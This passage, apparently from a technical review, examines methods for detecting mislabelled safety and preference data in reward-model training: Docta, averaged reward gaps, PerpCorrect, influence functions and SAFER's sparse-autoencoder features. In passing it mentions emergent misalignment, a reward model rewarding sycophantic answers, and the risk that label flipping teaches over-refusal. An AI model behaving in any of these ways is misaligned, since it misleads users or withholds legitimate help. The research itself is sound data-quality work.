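Some of the errors came from how Zhu, Wang and colleagues prepared the data. The Red-Team dataset has one harmfulness rating per conversation, but they split the conversations into single exchanges and gave each exchange its conversation's label. In one exchange whose label they corrected, a user wants help with a plan and the assistant asks what kind of help. This exchange was probably labelled harmful because of something said elsewhere in the conversation, so the annotator who rated the conversation may have made no mistake.

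### Two error rates for the same Anthropic data

The Harmless dataset, the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, has the highest label error rate in the audit. The team split each pair of dialogues into single texts, labelling the less harmful one "harmless" and the other "harmful". This mislabels one text whenever both dialogues are harmless or both are harmful, such as when both help plan a burglary. If half the pairs were like this, splitting would mislabel a quarter of the texts even if every annotator had chosen correctly.

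Splitting also breaks the assumption that mistakes are independent. The two dialogues usually differ only in the last reply, so each is likely to be the other's nearest neighbour, and they always have opposite labels. Neighbouring labels may then agree less often than by chance, which no transition matrix can produce under Docta's assumptions. The closest fit is a matrix with two identical rows, which would mean the labels contain no information, and the estimate for this dataset is almost exactly that. With identical rows, p drops out of the equations, so the Bayes threshold is unreliable. The 15.11% does not measure how often Anthropic's annotators made mistakes.

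Zhu, Wang and colleagues also ran Docta on intact pairs, joining the two dialogues into one text with a label recording whether the second was more harmful. Docta flagged 5.4% of the pairs. This is the better figure to quote for preference pairs because it concerns the judgement annotators made.

However, this method relies on neighbours sharing a true label, which they do only if the embedding captures the order of the two dialogues. Swapping the dialogues reverses the true label but changes none of the words. The published examples of flagged pairs are mixed. In one, a user asks about spying on Airbnb guests with cameras. The original label marks the reply "Wouldn't that be illegal and immoral?" as more harmful than a vague reply about security cameras, and Docta sensibly reverses it. In another, the user wants to post a bomb and both final replies refuse, but Docta marks the longer refusal,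 which explains the dangers, as more harmful.

### How much the cleaning helped

To test whether cleaner labels make better models, the team fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 2 to predict which of two Anthropic dialogues was more harmful. This was their closest experiment to training a reward model.

| Test items | Trained on original labels | Trained on cleaned labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
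| Each model tested on its own kind of label | 63.74% | 70.32% | 6.6 points |
| Only items where original and cleaned labels agree | 70.16% | 72.21% | 2.1 points |

The first row overstates the gain because the two models were scored on different test sets. The first model's test set still contained the original label errors, which cause some correct predictions to be marked wrong. Suppose a model is right on 72% of pairs. If 5.4% of the test labels are wrong at random, it will score about 69.6%, so correcting the test labels adds more than two points without improving the model. Cleaning also makes labels easier to predict, since it gives similar texts the same label. A model trained on cleaned labels will do well on a test set cleaned in the same way, even where the cleaning introduced mistakes.

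In the second row, both models are tested on the same items and labels, so 2.1 points is the fairer estimate. It may still be too high, because the test leaves out every item on which Docta disagreed with the annotators, even where the annotators were right. Many items seem to have been left out. For the first model's accuracy to rise from 63.74% to 70.16%, the second test must have dropped at least 9% of the items, even if the model had been wrong on all of them. Docta flagged only 5.4% of pairs overall, so either flagged pairs were unusually common in the test data or the two scores came from different training runs.

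The same pattern appears in smaller models, BERT and GPT-2, trained to classify single texts from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and Red-Team. Cleaning appeared to add between 1.6 and 5.3 points when each model was tested on the kind of label it was trained on, but between 0.1 and 1.1 points on the items where the two kinds of label agreed.

### Checking the flags by hand

In the most informative test of Docta's flags, in-house annotators rechecked toxicity labels on Jigsaw's comments, 1,000 that Docta had flagged and 1,000 that it had not. They found 415 errors among the flagged labels and 189 among the unflagged ones, so a flagged label was about twice as likely to be wrong. This makes the flags useful for deciding which labels to recheck, but flipping all 1,000 flagged labels would have introduced 585 errors while correcting 415.

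Zhu, Wang and colleagues report that Docta caught 68.7% of the errors, or 415 of the 604 found in the flagged and unflagged groups combined. That percentage applies only to a sample in which half the labels were flagged, whereas Docta flagged 4.82% of the full dataset. If the error rates in the two groups hold there, flagged errors make up about 2% of all labels and unflagged errors about 18%, so Docta caught roughly one error in ten. Some of the "errors" may reflect a different standard for toxicity, because the team counted a comment as toxic when as few as 30% of Jigsaw's raters had called it toxic.

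A second check gave much better results. A person labelled 200 random items from each of three datasets, with help from ChatGPT's explanations. Cleaning raised the share of correct labels from 89.3% to 95.9% in BeaverTails, from 91.5% to 96.6% in SafeRLHF and from 91.0% to 95.3% in the toxicity data. But a random sample of 200 BeaverTails items should contain only about 14 flagged labels, so these gains depend on a handful of cases. The toxicity result also conflicts with the first check, in which most of the flips would have been wrong. The first check deserves more weight for toxicity because it examined 1,000 flagged labels.

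### Whether similar safety texts share a label

Embedding models are good at detecting what a text is about, but a safety label often depends on what the response does. For example, the refusal "You cannot legally hack Amazon to get free books" repeats most of the question it answers, and instructions for the hack would share many of the same words. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) finds more generally that standard embeddings can place a text closer to one that takes the opposite stance in the same words than to one that takes the same stance in different words.

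Docta corrected the Amazon example, which BeaverTails had labelled unsafe, but some of Docta's other published corrections look wrong. Asked how vaccines cause autism, one SafeRLHF response blames mercury and formaldehyde, then adds that no proven evidence supports a link. Docta changed the response's label from unsafe to safe, perhaps because the texts most similar to it were ordinary medical answers.

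When neighbours have different true labels, the equations count the disagreement as annotator error. Suppose a dataset is half safe and half unsafe, with a 10% noise rate for both labels. Two neighbours with the same true label will have matching recorded labels 82% of the time. If one neighbour in ten has the opposite true label, matches fall to 75.6%, and the noise rate estimated from pairs is 14% instead of 10%. If one in five does, the estimate is 19%. This may be why Docta estimated error rates of 23% and 30% for Jigsaw's toxicity labels when the check of 200 random items found 9% wrong.

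Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022), in *Beyond Images*, tested the estimator on toxic comments by adding label errors at known rates. With about 11% of labels flipped, the estimated error rates were off by 14 percentage points on average, so assuming perfect labels would have been more accurate. The estimates were off by 11 points at 20% noise and 5 points at 40%. Errors already present in the comments' labels could account for part of this. They also attribute it to uninformative words, such as "the" and "is", which affect which texts count as neighbours. Giving less weight to the uninformative parts of the embedding reduced the gaps at the three noise levels to 9.8, 7.5 and 0.8 points.

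Ranking suspect labels can tolerate more neighbours from the wrong class than estimating the matrix can. Zhu, Dong and Liu found that, even with the best general-purpose embedding they tried, only 64% of photographs in a ten-class collection shared a class with all their nearest neighbours. Their detector still found human labelling errors in that collection with an F1 score of 87%, which combines the share of flags that are right and the share of errors found. A few misplaced neighbours out of ten rarely change which label is in the majority. In safety data, however, most of the neighbours could be misplaced if a refusal sits among compliant answers to the same question.

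Better embeddings would not fix errors that annotators share. In the dataset described earlier, 1,000 of 1,250 harmful requests framed as fiction had flipped labels. A fiction request's neighbours will mostly be other fiction requests, four in five of which are mislabelled. The wrong labels would look normal, while the 250 correct ones would get the lowest scores, and Docta might flip them. Docta is therefore best suited to scattered mistakes, which harm a reward model least, and it can make a concentrated error worse.

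Before relying on Docta, a trainer could take a few hundred responses with trusted labels, find each one's nearest neighbours and count how many share its label. The sample should include refusals and compliant answers to the same prompt, because these are most likely to fail.

### What later work kept

The transition matrix has stayed in use longer for filtering general training data than for safety work. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (2024) applies the same two-neighbour equations to quality scores that language models give to training examples, and *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) reuses that procedure to find and correct doubtful scores. Both still assume that neighbours' errors are independent, which is questionable when one model gives all the scores, since it may make the same mistake on similar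 texts. *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets* (2026) tries the scoring rule on labelled objects in images and notes that the rule is sensitive to the choice of embedding and distance measure.

Recent safety projects have tended to use models to judge each text instead of comparing it with its neighbours. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three language models relabelled samples from nine safety datasets, and people settled the cases where the models disagreed. *DT-Guard* (2026) compares a model's safety label with the original one, keeps the matches and sends the rest to repeated voting and expert review. It also allows a "borderline" label for doubtful texts. For preference pairs, Yeh and Li compare cleaning methods that include judge models and reward model scores. Both can distinguish a refusal from a compliant answer even when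 the two share most of their words.

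## Finding errors from a reward model's scores and gradients

A trained reward model usually ranks some of its training pairs in the opposite order to their labels. If thousands of pairs have trained it to score refusals above instructions for making poison, a single pair with the opposite label will rarely change that, so the pair's reward gap will stay negative. A negative gap is therefore a reason to check the label.

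### The average reward gap

Wang, Zheng and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024). They trained ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF pairs, shuffling the training order each time, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. About 25% of the training pairs had an average gap below zero.

In one example, a user asks for the singer Demi Lovato's home address. The chosen response refuses, the rejected one supplies an address, and the average gap is 9.16. In another pair, both responses ask what kind of running the user means, and the gap is 0.003. A pair about studying for a test has a gap of −5.86, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the recorded label a probability of about 0.3%.

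Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4 relabel their validation pairs, which they sorted by average gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the pairs in the lowest group, 54.4% in a group with a gap near zero and 95.6% in the highest group. They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data, ordered by average gap. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about the same as guessing. Flipping the labels in the two lowest tenths clearly improved the models trained on them.

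The flipping result is weaker evidence of mislabelling than it looks. The lowest pairs are by construction those whose labels contradict the pattern in the rest of the data, and most validation labels follow that pattern. A model trained only on the lowest pairs would therefore do badly on the validation set whether their labels were mistakes or sincere minority opinions. GPT-4's verdicts are more independent, but they cover validation pairs, whose labels the ten models had never seen. A trainer wants to clean the training pairs, whose wrong labels the models may have learned.

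Yeh and Li tested a version of the method that averages over eight models with different random seeds and treats the pairs with the lowest averages as mislabelled. They tried cut-offs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result, so anyone using the method needs an outside measure of quality to choose a cut-off.

### Votes from outside reward models

A trainer can also use reward models that other people trained on other data. Yeh and Li took six high-scoring public models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model that scores the rejected response above the chosen one counts as a vote against the label. One rule flags a pair only if there are six such votes, and a looser rule requires a majority, or at least four.

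If each model ordered a pair correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the four-vote rule would catch 90% of wrong labels and flag 1.7% of right ones. If 10% of labels were wrong, about 85% of its flags would be correct. The unanimous rule would flag almost no correct labels, but it would catch only 26% of the wrong ones. A real committee will probably do worse, because reward models often share training data and therefore make the same mistakes. Even so, removing the pairs that a majority voted against gave the highest average reward on all four datasets in Yeh and Li's benchmark.

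The committee's votes also reflect the preferences its reward models were trained on. Models trained mostly on helpfulness might score whichever of the two protest plans in the PKU-SafeRLHF guide is better written more highly, and their votes could then count against a correct harmlessness label.

### Perplexity after a little clean training

PerpCorrect, which Kong, Xu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2024 in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, uses a language model's own probabilities instead of a reward model's scores. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so predictable text has a low perplexity. For each pair, the method computes

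PPLDiff = log PPL(prompt + chosen) − log PPL(prompt + rejected)

A model with good preferences should give the better response a lower perplexity, so a high PPLDiff points to a wrong label. (One passage of the paper states the rule the other way round, which contradicts the definition.)

A model with no preference training cannot make this distinction. Its PPLDiff values form a single bell curve around zero, with right and wrong labels mixed together. Kong and colleagues therefore train the model with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels are known to be right, which separates the values into two overlapping bell curves. Swapping the labels of a pair only changes the sign of its PPLDiff, so they assume that the two curves are mirror images and put the cut-off where they cross. They then take the clearest pairs from both ends, flip the labels of those at the high end, train the model further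 on all of them, and repeat the process. Finally, they flip every pair above the cut-off.

The result depends heavily on how far apart the curves are. If 20% of the labels start out wrong and the means are one standard deviation either side of zero, flipping at the crossing point would leave 11% of the labels wrong, compared with less than 2% if the means are two standard deviations from zero.

Kong and colleagues tested PerpCorrect by flipping labels at random. On Golden HH, a dataset with about 12,000 training pairs, 40% noise reduced a reward model's accuracy to 86.3%, and cleaning raised it to 93.2%. At 10% noise, cleaning made no real difference (96.6% without, 96.4% with). The gain was much larger for DPO, from 53.2% to 94.9% at 40% noise. In a separate DPO test at 40% noise, accuracy was 81.4% with 10 clean pairs and 95.4% with 50.

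These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The Llama 2 models in the Docta experiments scored between 64% and 72% on ordinary Anthropic pairs, so Golden HH seems to be unusually easy. The mirror-image assumption also holds only if the wrong labels fall on a random sample of pairs. Real annotators probably make more mistakes on pairs that are hard to judge, and those pairs have a PPLDiff near zero whether the label is right or wrong.

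In safety data, a stock refusal is short and predictable, so a safety-trained model may give it a low perplexity even when the request is harmless. PerpCorrect could then flag pairs that correctly prefer a helpful answer, and flipping their labels would teach over-refusal.

### Memorised errors and hard pairs

The main weakness of the reward gap is that a model can memorise the labels the gap is meant to check. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* that standard training pushes reward models to do this. After enough passes over the data, a mislabelled pair can have a clearly positive gap, just like a correctly labelled one.

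Averaging scores over several training seeds helps only a little. It removes chance differences between runs, such as the order of the pairs, but every model was trained on the same wrong label and may have memorised it. Held-out scoring addresses this more directly. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other. They do this three times, so each pair gets three scores from models that weren't trained on its label. However, each model is trained on only half the data. Splitting the data into ten parts would allow each model to train on 90% of it, but each split would require ten training runs.

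Outside reward models cannot have memorised the labels either, provided the dataset was not in their training data. But scores from outside or held-out models don't distinguish a wrong label from a hard pair. Suppose careful annotators would split 60 to 40 over two responses. A perfectly calibrated reward model gives the majority's label a gap of 0.41 and the minority's a gap of −0.41, so 40% of the honest labels on such pairs have negative gaps. The 25% of HH-RLHF pairs with negative average gaps are therefore only possible errors, and 25% is not an estimate of the noise rate.

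GPT-4 also has difficulty with low-gap pairs. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each and ranked them by the absolute size of the gap. In the top fifth, GPT-4 gave the same answer all 12 times for more than half the pairs and matched 83% of the original labels. In the bottom fifth, it did so for less than 40% of the pairs and matched fewer than half of the labels. Filtering by the absolute size of the gap removes close calls, but it would keep the pair with a gap of −5.86 as a strong preference.

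Gao and colleagues tested directly whether hard pairs are mislabelled. They flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs in a well-curated dataset of about 7,000, and the trained policy did not improve. Larger models could also use more of the hard pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that many of the labels were right but difficult to learn.

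This result is compatible with the improvement Wang and colleagues got from flipping. Flipping a group of pairs helps only if most of them are mislabelled. The lowest 20% of HH-RLHF pairs all had negative gaps, while the hardest 40% of a cleaner dataset probably includes many correctly labelled pairs with small positive gaps. Gao and colleagues' experiment shows that most of the hard pairs were not errors, but a fair number still could have been.

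The type of label also affects the number of flags. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, an open-source library that compares labels with a model's predicted probabilities, on several datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF and 39.0% in HH-RLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF labels were severity ratings, which describe one response at a time and are easier to predict. The HH-RLHF figure covers 321,600 single responses, about two for each of the dataset's 160,000 pairs, so it has the same problem as Docta's figure for split pairs.

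More seeds and held-out folds don't help find errors that annotators share, because each fold contains the same errors in about the same proportion. In the earlier example of fiction requests, the wrong labels have a gap of 1.21 and the right ones a gap of −1.21, so the method flags the right ones. An outside committee could catch these shared errors if its members learned from annotators who read fiction requests differently.

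Heavy random noise can also distort the scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF after random swaps of up to half the labels. With 30% of the labels swapped, one model's accuracy was still above 61%, although the average score gap had shrunk steadily. Accuracy is therefore a weak indicator that the gaps are becoming less useful. With 50% swapped, the labels contain no information, but the scores still correlated with response length (0.39, compared with 0.16 for the original labels). A detector built on such a model would tend to flag pairs in which the chosen response is shorter. Refusals are often shorter than the harmful answers they are paired with, so the detector would flag many correct safety labels.

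### Influence on a trusted set

An influence function estimates whether giving one training pair slightly more weight would raise or lower the loss on a trusted set, a small set of pairs whose labels someone has checked. Giving more weight to a mislabelled pair should raise the loss. Influence functions, which come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, require only one trained model. Measuring the effect by retraining without each pair in turn would take 100,000 training runs for a dataset of 100,000 pairs.

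At the end of training, the average gradient of the loss is zero, because no small change in the parameters would reduce the loss. Adding a small weight ε to pair i upsets this balance. The parameters then move until the curvature of the loss restores it:

change in parameters ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of the loss on pair i, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying by the gradient of the trusted loss L gives the effect on the trusted set per unit of weight:

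influence(i) = −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

A pair is harmful if its value is positive, because extra weight on it raises the trusted loss, and helpful if its value is negative. Removing one of n pairs is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it changes the trusted loss by about −influence(i)/n. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) gives this derivation, and Min and colleagues use the same sign convention for reward models. Some papers leave out the minus sign, so a high score means a helpful pair.

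The estimate is accurate in a simple case. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs of one kind, ten of them mislabelled, and the model's only parameter is the reward gap between the two responses in each pair. The trusted set is one correctly labelled pair of the same kind. The formula gives each wrong label an influence of 1.00 and each right one −0.11. The predicted drop in trusted loss from removing one wrong label is its influence divided by the 100 pairs, or 0.0100. Refitting the model to the other 99 pairs lowers the loss by 0.0101.

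Unlike the reward gap, influence can reveal errors that annotators share. For the fiction requests with an 80% noise rate, the same calculation gives each wrong label an influence of 1.00 and each right one about −3.3, so the wrong ones can be identified as harmful. This works only if the trusted set contains correctly labelled fiction requests. Otherwise, the wrong labels may have almost no influence on the trusted loss, and the method will miss them.

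### Making the calculation affordable

For a real reward model, H is far too large to compute. Min and colleagues started from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones fixed. They still had 42 million parameters to train, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. H may also have no usable inverse, because developers normally stop training before the loss reaches a minimum.

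Min and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf, which needs only the gradient of each training pair:

H⁻¹ ≈ (1/nλ) Σⱼ [ I − vⱼvⱼᵀ / (λ + vⱼᵀvⱼ) ]

vⱼ is the gradient of the loss on pair j, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the calculation stable. The formula treats H as an average of simple matrices, one per pair, each of which has an exact inverse. It then averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. The two are not equal, and the worst-case error grows with the size of the model's layers, but the whole calculation reduces to dot products between gradients.

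Each gradient takes 160 MB, so storing 100,000 of them would need 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues compress each gradient by shuffling its 42 million entries, multiplying each entry by a random +1 or −1, dividing the entries into 65,536 equal bins and summing each bin. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. In the dot product of two compressed gradients, the products of unrelated entries cancel on average, so the result is roughly the dot product of the original gradients.

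Compression reduces each gradient to 256 KB and the full set to 24.4 GB. Computing and compressing the gradients for 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds. DataInf without compression took 28.8 hours and detected errors about equally well. The stored gradients can also be reused to try a different trusted set with little extra compute.

Approximate influence scores can still be wrong. Zhu and Cangelosi review studies that compared them with the results of retraining neural networks. The studies found discrepancies, caused partly by random starting points and the way training proceeds. A trainer therefore has to test the scores on errors whose locations are known.

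### Tests on Anthropic's helpfulness data

Min and colleagues did this with two sets of 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In the first, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to make the longer response the chosen one. In the second, they flipped 4.17% to make the more sycophantic response the chosen one, using ratings from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The trusted set for length contained 2,629 validation pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and the trusted set for sycophancy contained 171 in which the chosen response was less sycophantic. They selected these pairs to oppose the bias and kept Anthropic's labels.

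The table gives the area under the detection curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random flipped pair gets a more suspicious score than a random unflipped one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Length | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the trusted set | 0.800 | 0.711 |
| Reward model's probability for the recorded label | 0.616 | 0.585 |
| Uncertainty of that probability (entropy) | 0.589 | 0.533 |
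| Distance from the trusted set's average (Mahalanobis) | 0.576 | 0.560 |
| Distance from the nearest trusted pairs | 0.582 | 0.533 |

Ranking pairs by the model's probability for the label is the same as ranking them by reward gap, so the second row tests the gap. It does poorly, but the result comes from one model trained on the same pairs for four epochs, without averaging or held-out folds. Memorisation should do the most damage under these conditions. The comparison also favours influence because, unlike the reward gap, it uses the trusted set, which shows the direction of the bias.

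Min and colleagues also asked GPT-4o which response in each pair was more helpful. At the same false-alarm rate as GPT-4o, influence found 5.3% more of the flipped pairs for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and newer judge models may do better.

With an AUC of 0.800, the detector has to flag 34% of the other pairs to catch 80% of those flipped for length. Among 15,000 pairs, it would flag about 790 flipped pairs and 4,700 others, some of which may be errors that were already in the data. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing which pairs to recheck first than for correcting labels automatically.

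Min and colleagues next ran the method on the original labels, without adding errors. Four people, two of them co-authors, compared the two responses in each of the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence scores and each of 100 random pairs. They did not know which response Anthropic's annotators had chosen.

| Sample | Mislabelled | Correct | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, 100 highest scores | 47 | 38 | 15 |
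| Length, 100 random pairs | 13 | 69 | 18 |
| Sycophancy, 100 highest scores | 55 | 36 | 9 |
| Sycophancy, 100 random pairs | 33 | 59 | 8 |

With the length set, a flagged pair was 3.6 times as likely to be mislabelled as a random one. With the sycophancy set, it was only 1.7 times as likely, mainly because the random pairs contained many apparent errors. Flipping all 100 pairs flagged for length would correct 47 labels but introduce 38 errors, so people would still need to review them.

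Retraining a reward model after flipping the 9.84% of pairs with the highest length scores made it favour shorter responses, but there is little sign that it became better at judging helpfulness. Its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 64.1% on validation pairs where the shorter response was better, but fell from 44.9% to 38.1% on pairs where the longer response was better. Weighted by the size of the two groups, overall accuracy rose from about 47% to 49%. Even the model trained on data with no added errors scores about 49% by this calculation, which is no better than guessing, so the retraining results are hard to interpret.

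### What a trusted set for safety would need

The choice of trusted set largely determines what the method treats as an error. When Min and colleagues replaced their length set with pairs in which the longer response was better, the AUC fell from 0.800 to 0.202, meaning the detector now tended to rank correct labels as more suspect than wrong ones. A safety set containing only harmful requests and refusals could fail in the same way, by flagging pairs as errors because they prefer a helpful answer. The set therefore also needs harmless requests that contain alarming words, with the helpful answer marked as chosen.

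The trusted pairs should also resemble the training data. The AUC for length fell to 0.620 when the trusted set was 145 pairs from HelpSteer2, whose prompts come from real ChatGPT users and whose responses come from a newer model. For safety, this probably means taking the trusted pairs from the dataset that needs cleaning, then relabelling them under a written standard. They should include the framings that annotators are likely to misread, such as fiction.

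The size of the trusted set seems to be less of a problem. Min and colleagues found that about 50 trusted pairs were enough for length bias and about 100 for sycophancy. Each of those sets covered a single bias, but PKU-SafeRLHF has 19 categories of harm. If each category needed 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones that resemble them, the set would contain 1,900 pairs. Computing a separate influence score for each category would make sense, because a pair that helps with one category and harms another could have a total score near zero.

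Selecting the pairs that most improve performance on a trusted set is riskier than removing those that worsen it. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divided 5,000 general preference pairs into thirds by influence and continued DPO training on each third. The most harmful third made the policy worse on test pairs, the most helpful third caused overfitting, and the middle third worked best. Influence also had a correlation of up to 0.67 with the reward gap, which takes much less compute to calculate. But the validation pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs and would share its systematic errors. On the mislabelled fiction requests, where a correct trusted set matters most, influence and the reward gap would give opposite results.

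Researchers have begun to use influence in safety training, though mostly for purposes other than finding wrong preference labels. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) examines emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence reduced the rate of misaligned answers only from 45% to 40%. Removing the 20% that the WildGuard moderation tool rated most harmful made no significant difference, so a harmfulness rating alone would have missed the most influential examples.

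In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) traced a small Llama model's refusals to 200 fine-tuning examples, each a prompt with a single response. They identified examples that mainly affected internal features other than the intended ones. Retraining without those examples raised accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points.

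## Filtering pairs by safety features inside the reward model

A reward gap measures how strongly a reward model's scores conflict with a label, but not why they conflict. A pair may have a negative gap because its chosen response explains how to steal a password, or only because that response is short. To separate safety errors from other conflicts, Shi and colleagues developed SAFER, which examines a reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce a score.

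### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. The list has 2,048 numbers in the smaller of the two reward models that Shi and colleagues used. Each number is hard to interpret on its own because the model represents far more than 2,048 concepts and most numbers contribute to many of them.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Its first half, the encoder, computes

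z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

Here x is the list of activations, b is a learned offset and W_enc is a learned matrix with one row for each of 16,384 features. Multiplying by the matrix gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the 64 largest and sets the rest to zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from those 64:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, a fixed vector of 2,048 numbers, so x̂ is a weighted sum of 64 directions plus the offset. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂.

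Only 64 features are active at a time, so the reconstruction works best if each feature captures a pattern that recurs in text. Many of these patterns make sense to people, although nobody chose them in advance. To interpret a feature, a researcher collects the texts that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share. In SAFER, one feature is active in refusals to give illegal guidance and another in insults. Such descriptions are guesses from examples and can be wrong or incomplete.

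### How SAFER scores a pair

Shi and colleagues first trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then trained an autoencoder on activations from three quarters of the way through each model. Because safety data is scarce, they started with 100 million tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned on the safety pairs. The fine-tuning used only the last token of each sentence, usually a punctuation mark, where activations tend to carry information about the whole sentence.

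The next step is to find features that distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones. For each feature i, SAFER adds up the activations at sentence ends over all the chosen responses (hᵢ⁺) and over all the rejected ones (hᵢ⁻), and computes a contrast score:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. Without it, a feature that was active only once, in a chosen response, would get the maximum score of 1.

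GPT-4o then read texts that activate the features with the largest contrast scores, positive or negative, and rated each feature's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Shi and colleagues chose the 32 features used in SAFER from those rated 5. This step removes features that separate the responses for reasons other than safety, such as layout. To check the ratings, people also rated 500 random features. Their ratings matched GPT-4o's for over 80% of the features and never differed by more than two points.

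A feature with a positive contrast score counts as safe, and one with a negative score counts as unsafe. For a single response, Φ is the total activation of the safe features minus the total activation of the unsafe ones. The score of a pair is

score = Φ(chosen) / |T⁺| − Φ(rejected) / |T⁻|

where |T⁺| and |T⁻| are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. SAFER removes the pairs with the lowest scores, and a new reward model trains on the rest. Training the autoencoders and extracting the features took about 15 hours of computing on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 150 hours for training the reward models.

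A toy dataset with three features shows how the formulas work. C is 800, the average of 1,000, 800 and 600.

| Feature | Total in chosen responses | Total in rejected responses | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 900 | 100 | 0.44 |
| Privacy | 500 | 300 | 0.13 |
| Hacking instructions | 150 | 450 | −0.21 |

Suppose a user asks how to read a colleague's email. One response is a 20-token refusal with activations of 6 for refusal, 2 for privacy and 0 for hacking. Its Φ is 8, or 0.40 per token. The other response is 50 tokens of instructions with activations of 0, 1 and 11. Its Φ is −10, or −0.20 per token. If the annotator chose the refusal, the pair scores 0.40 − (−0.20) = 0.60. If the annotator chose the instructions, it scores −0.60 and becomes a candidate for removal.

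Dividing by length can make a correctly labelled pair look suspect. If the refusal continued with 60 tokens of neutral advice that activated none of the three features, its score per token would fall from 0.40 to 0.10. A pair that correctly preferred this more helpful refusal to the original would score −0.30.

### What removal did to the reward models

The table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, in percent, after removing the lowest-scoring pairs or the same number of random pairs.

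| Pairs removed | 1B, SAFER | 1B, random | 3B, SAFER | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.30 | 92.30 | 94.86 | 94.86 |
| 2% | 93.06 | 92.57 | 95.41 | 94.59 |
| 4% | 94.20 | 92.97 | 96.46 | 94.32 |
| 6% | 93.33 | 92.03 | 95.56 | 94.73 |
| 8% | 93.38 | 92.84 | 95.95 | 94.73 |
| 10% | 93.42 | 91.22 | 95.76 | 94.05 |

Both models did best after SAFER removed 4% of the pairs, or about 4,100. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest reward gaps instead gave 92.84% and 94.46%. Beyond 4%, SAFER's scores fell by up to about a point and then levelled off. Shi and colleagues suggest that the first few per cent removed contain the misaligned pairs, while further removal discards rare boundary cases that the model needs.

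The scores for 8% removal are uncertain, because the paper's ablation tables give lower figures for what appears to be the same experiment: 92.86% instead of 93.38% for the 1B model, and 94.83% instead of 95.95% for the 3B model. By the lower figure, the 3B model did no better than it did without cleaning. The chat scores for 10% removal also differ between tables, by about a point for each model.

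Lambert and colleagues weight every prompt in the safety section equally, so a score converts into a number of test items. With 740 items, the best gain is 14 items for the 1B model and about 12 for the 3B model. Compared with random removal at 4%, SAFER led to about 9 more correct items for the 1B model and about 16 more for the 3B model.

The cleaned models scored higher than the originals by 1.9 percentage points for the 1B model and 1.6 for the 3B model. If the original and cleaned models had been tested on separate random sets of items, the standard errors of these differences would be 1.3 and 1.1 points. Each gain would then be about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance. But all the models were tested on the same items, so this calculation overstates the uncertainty. A net gain of 14 items for the 1B model would be a clear improvement if the cleaned model corrected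 14 items and got no new ones wrong, but could plausibly be chance if it corrected 40 and got 26 new ones wrong. The published totals do not distinguish these cases.

Training also varies from run to run. The five 1B models trained after random removal differ by as many as 13 items. Another 1B model, trained after Shi and colleagues flipped a random 0.5% of the labels, scored 93.24%, seven items better than the model trained on the original labels. Random errors should not improve a reward model, so a gain of that size can arise by chance.

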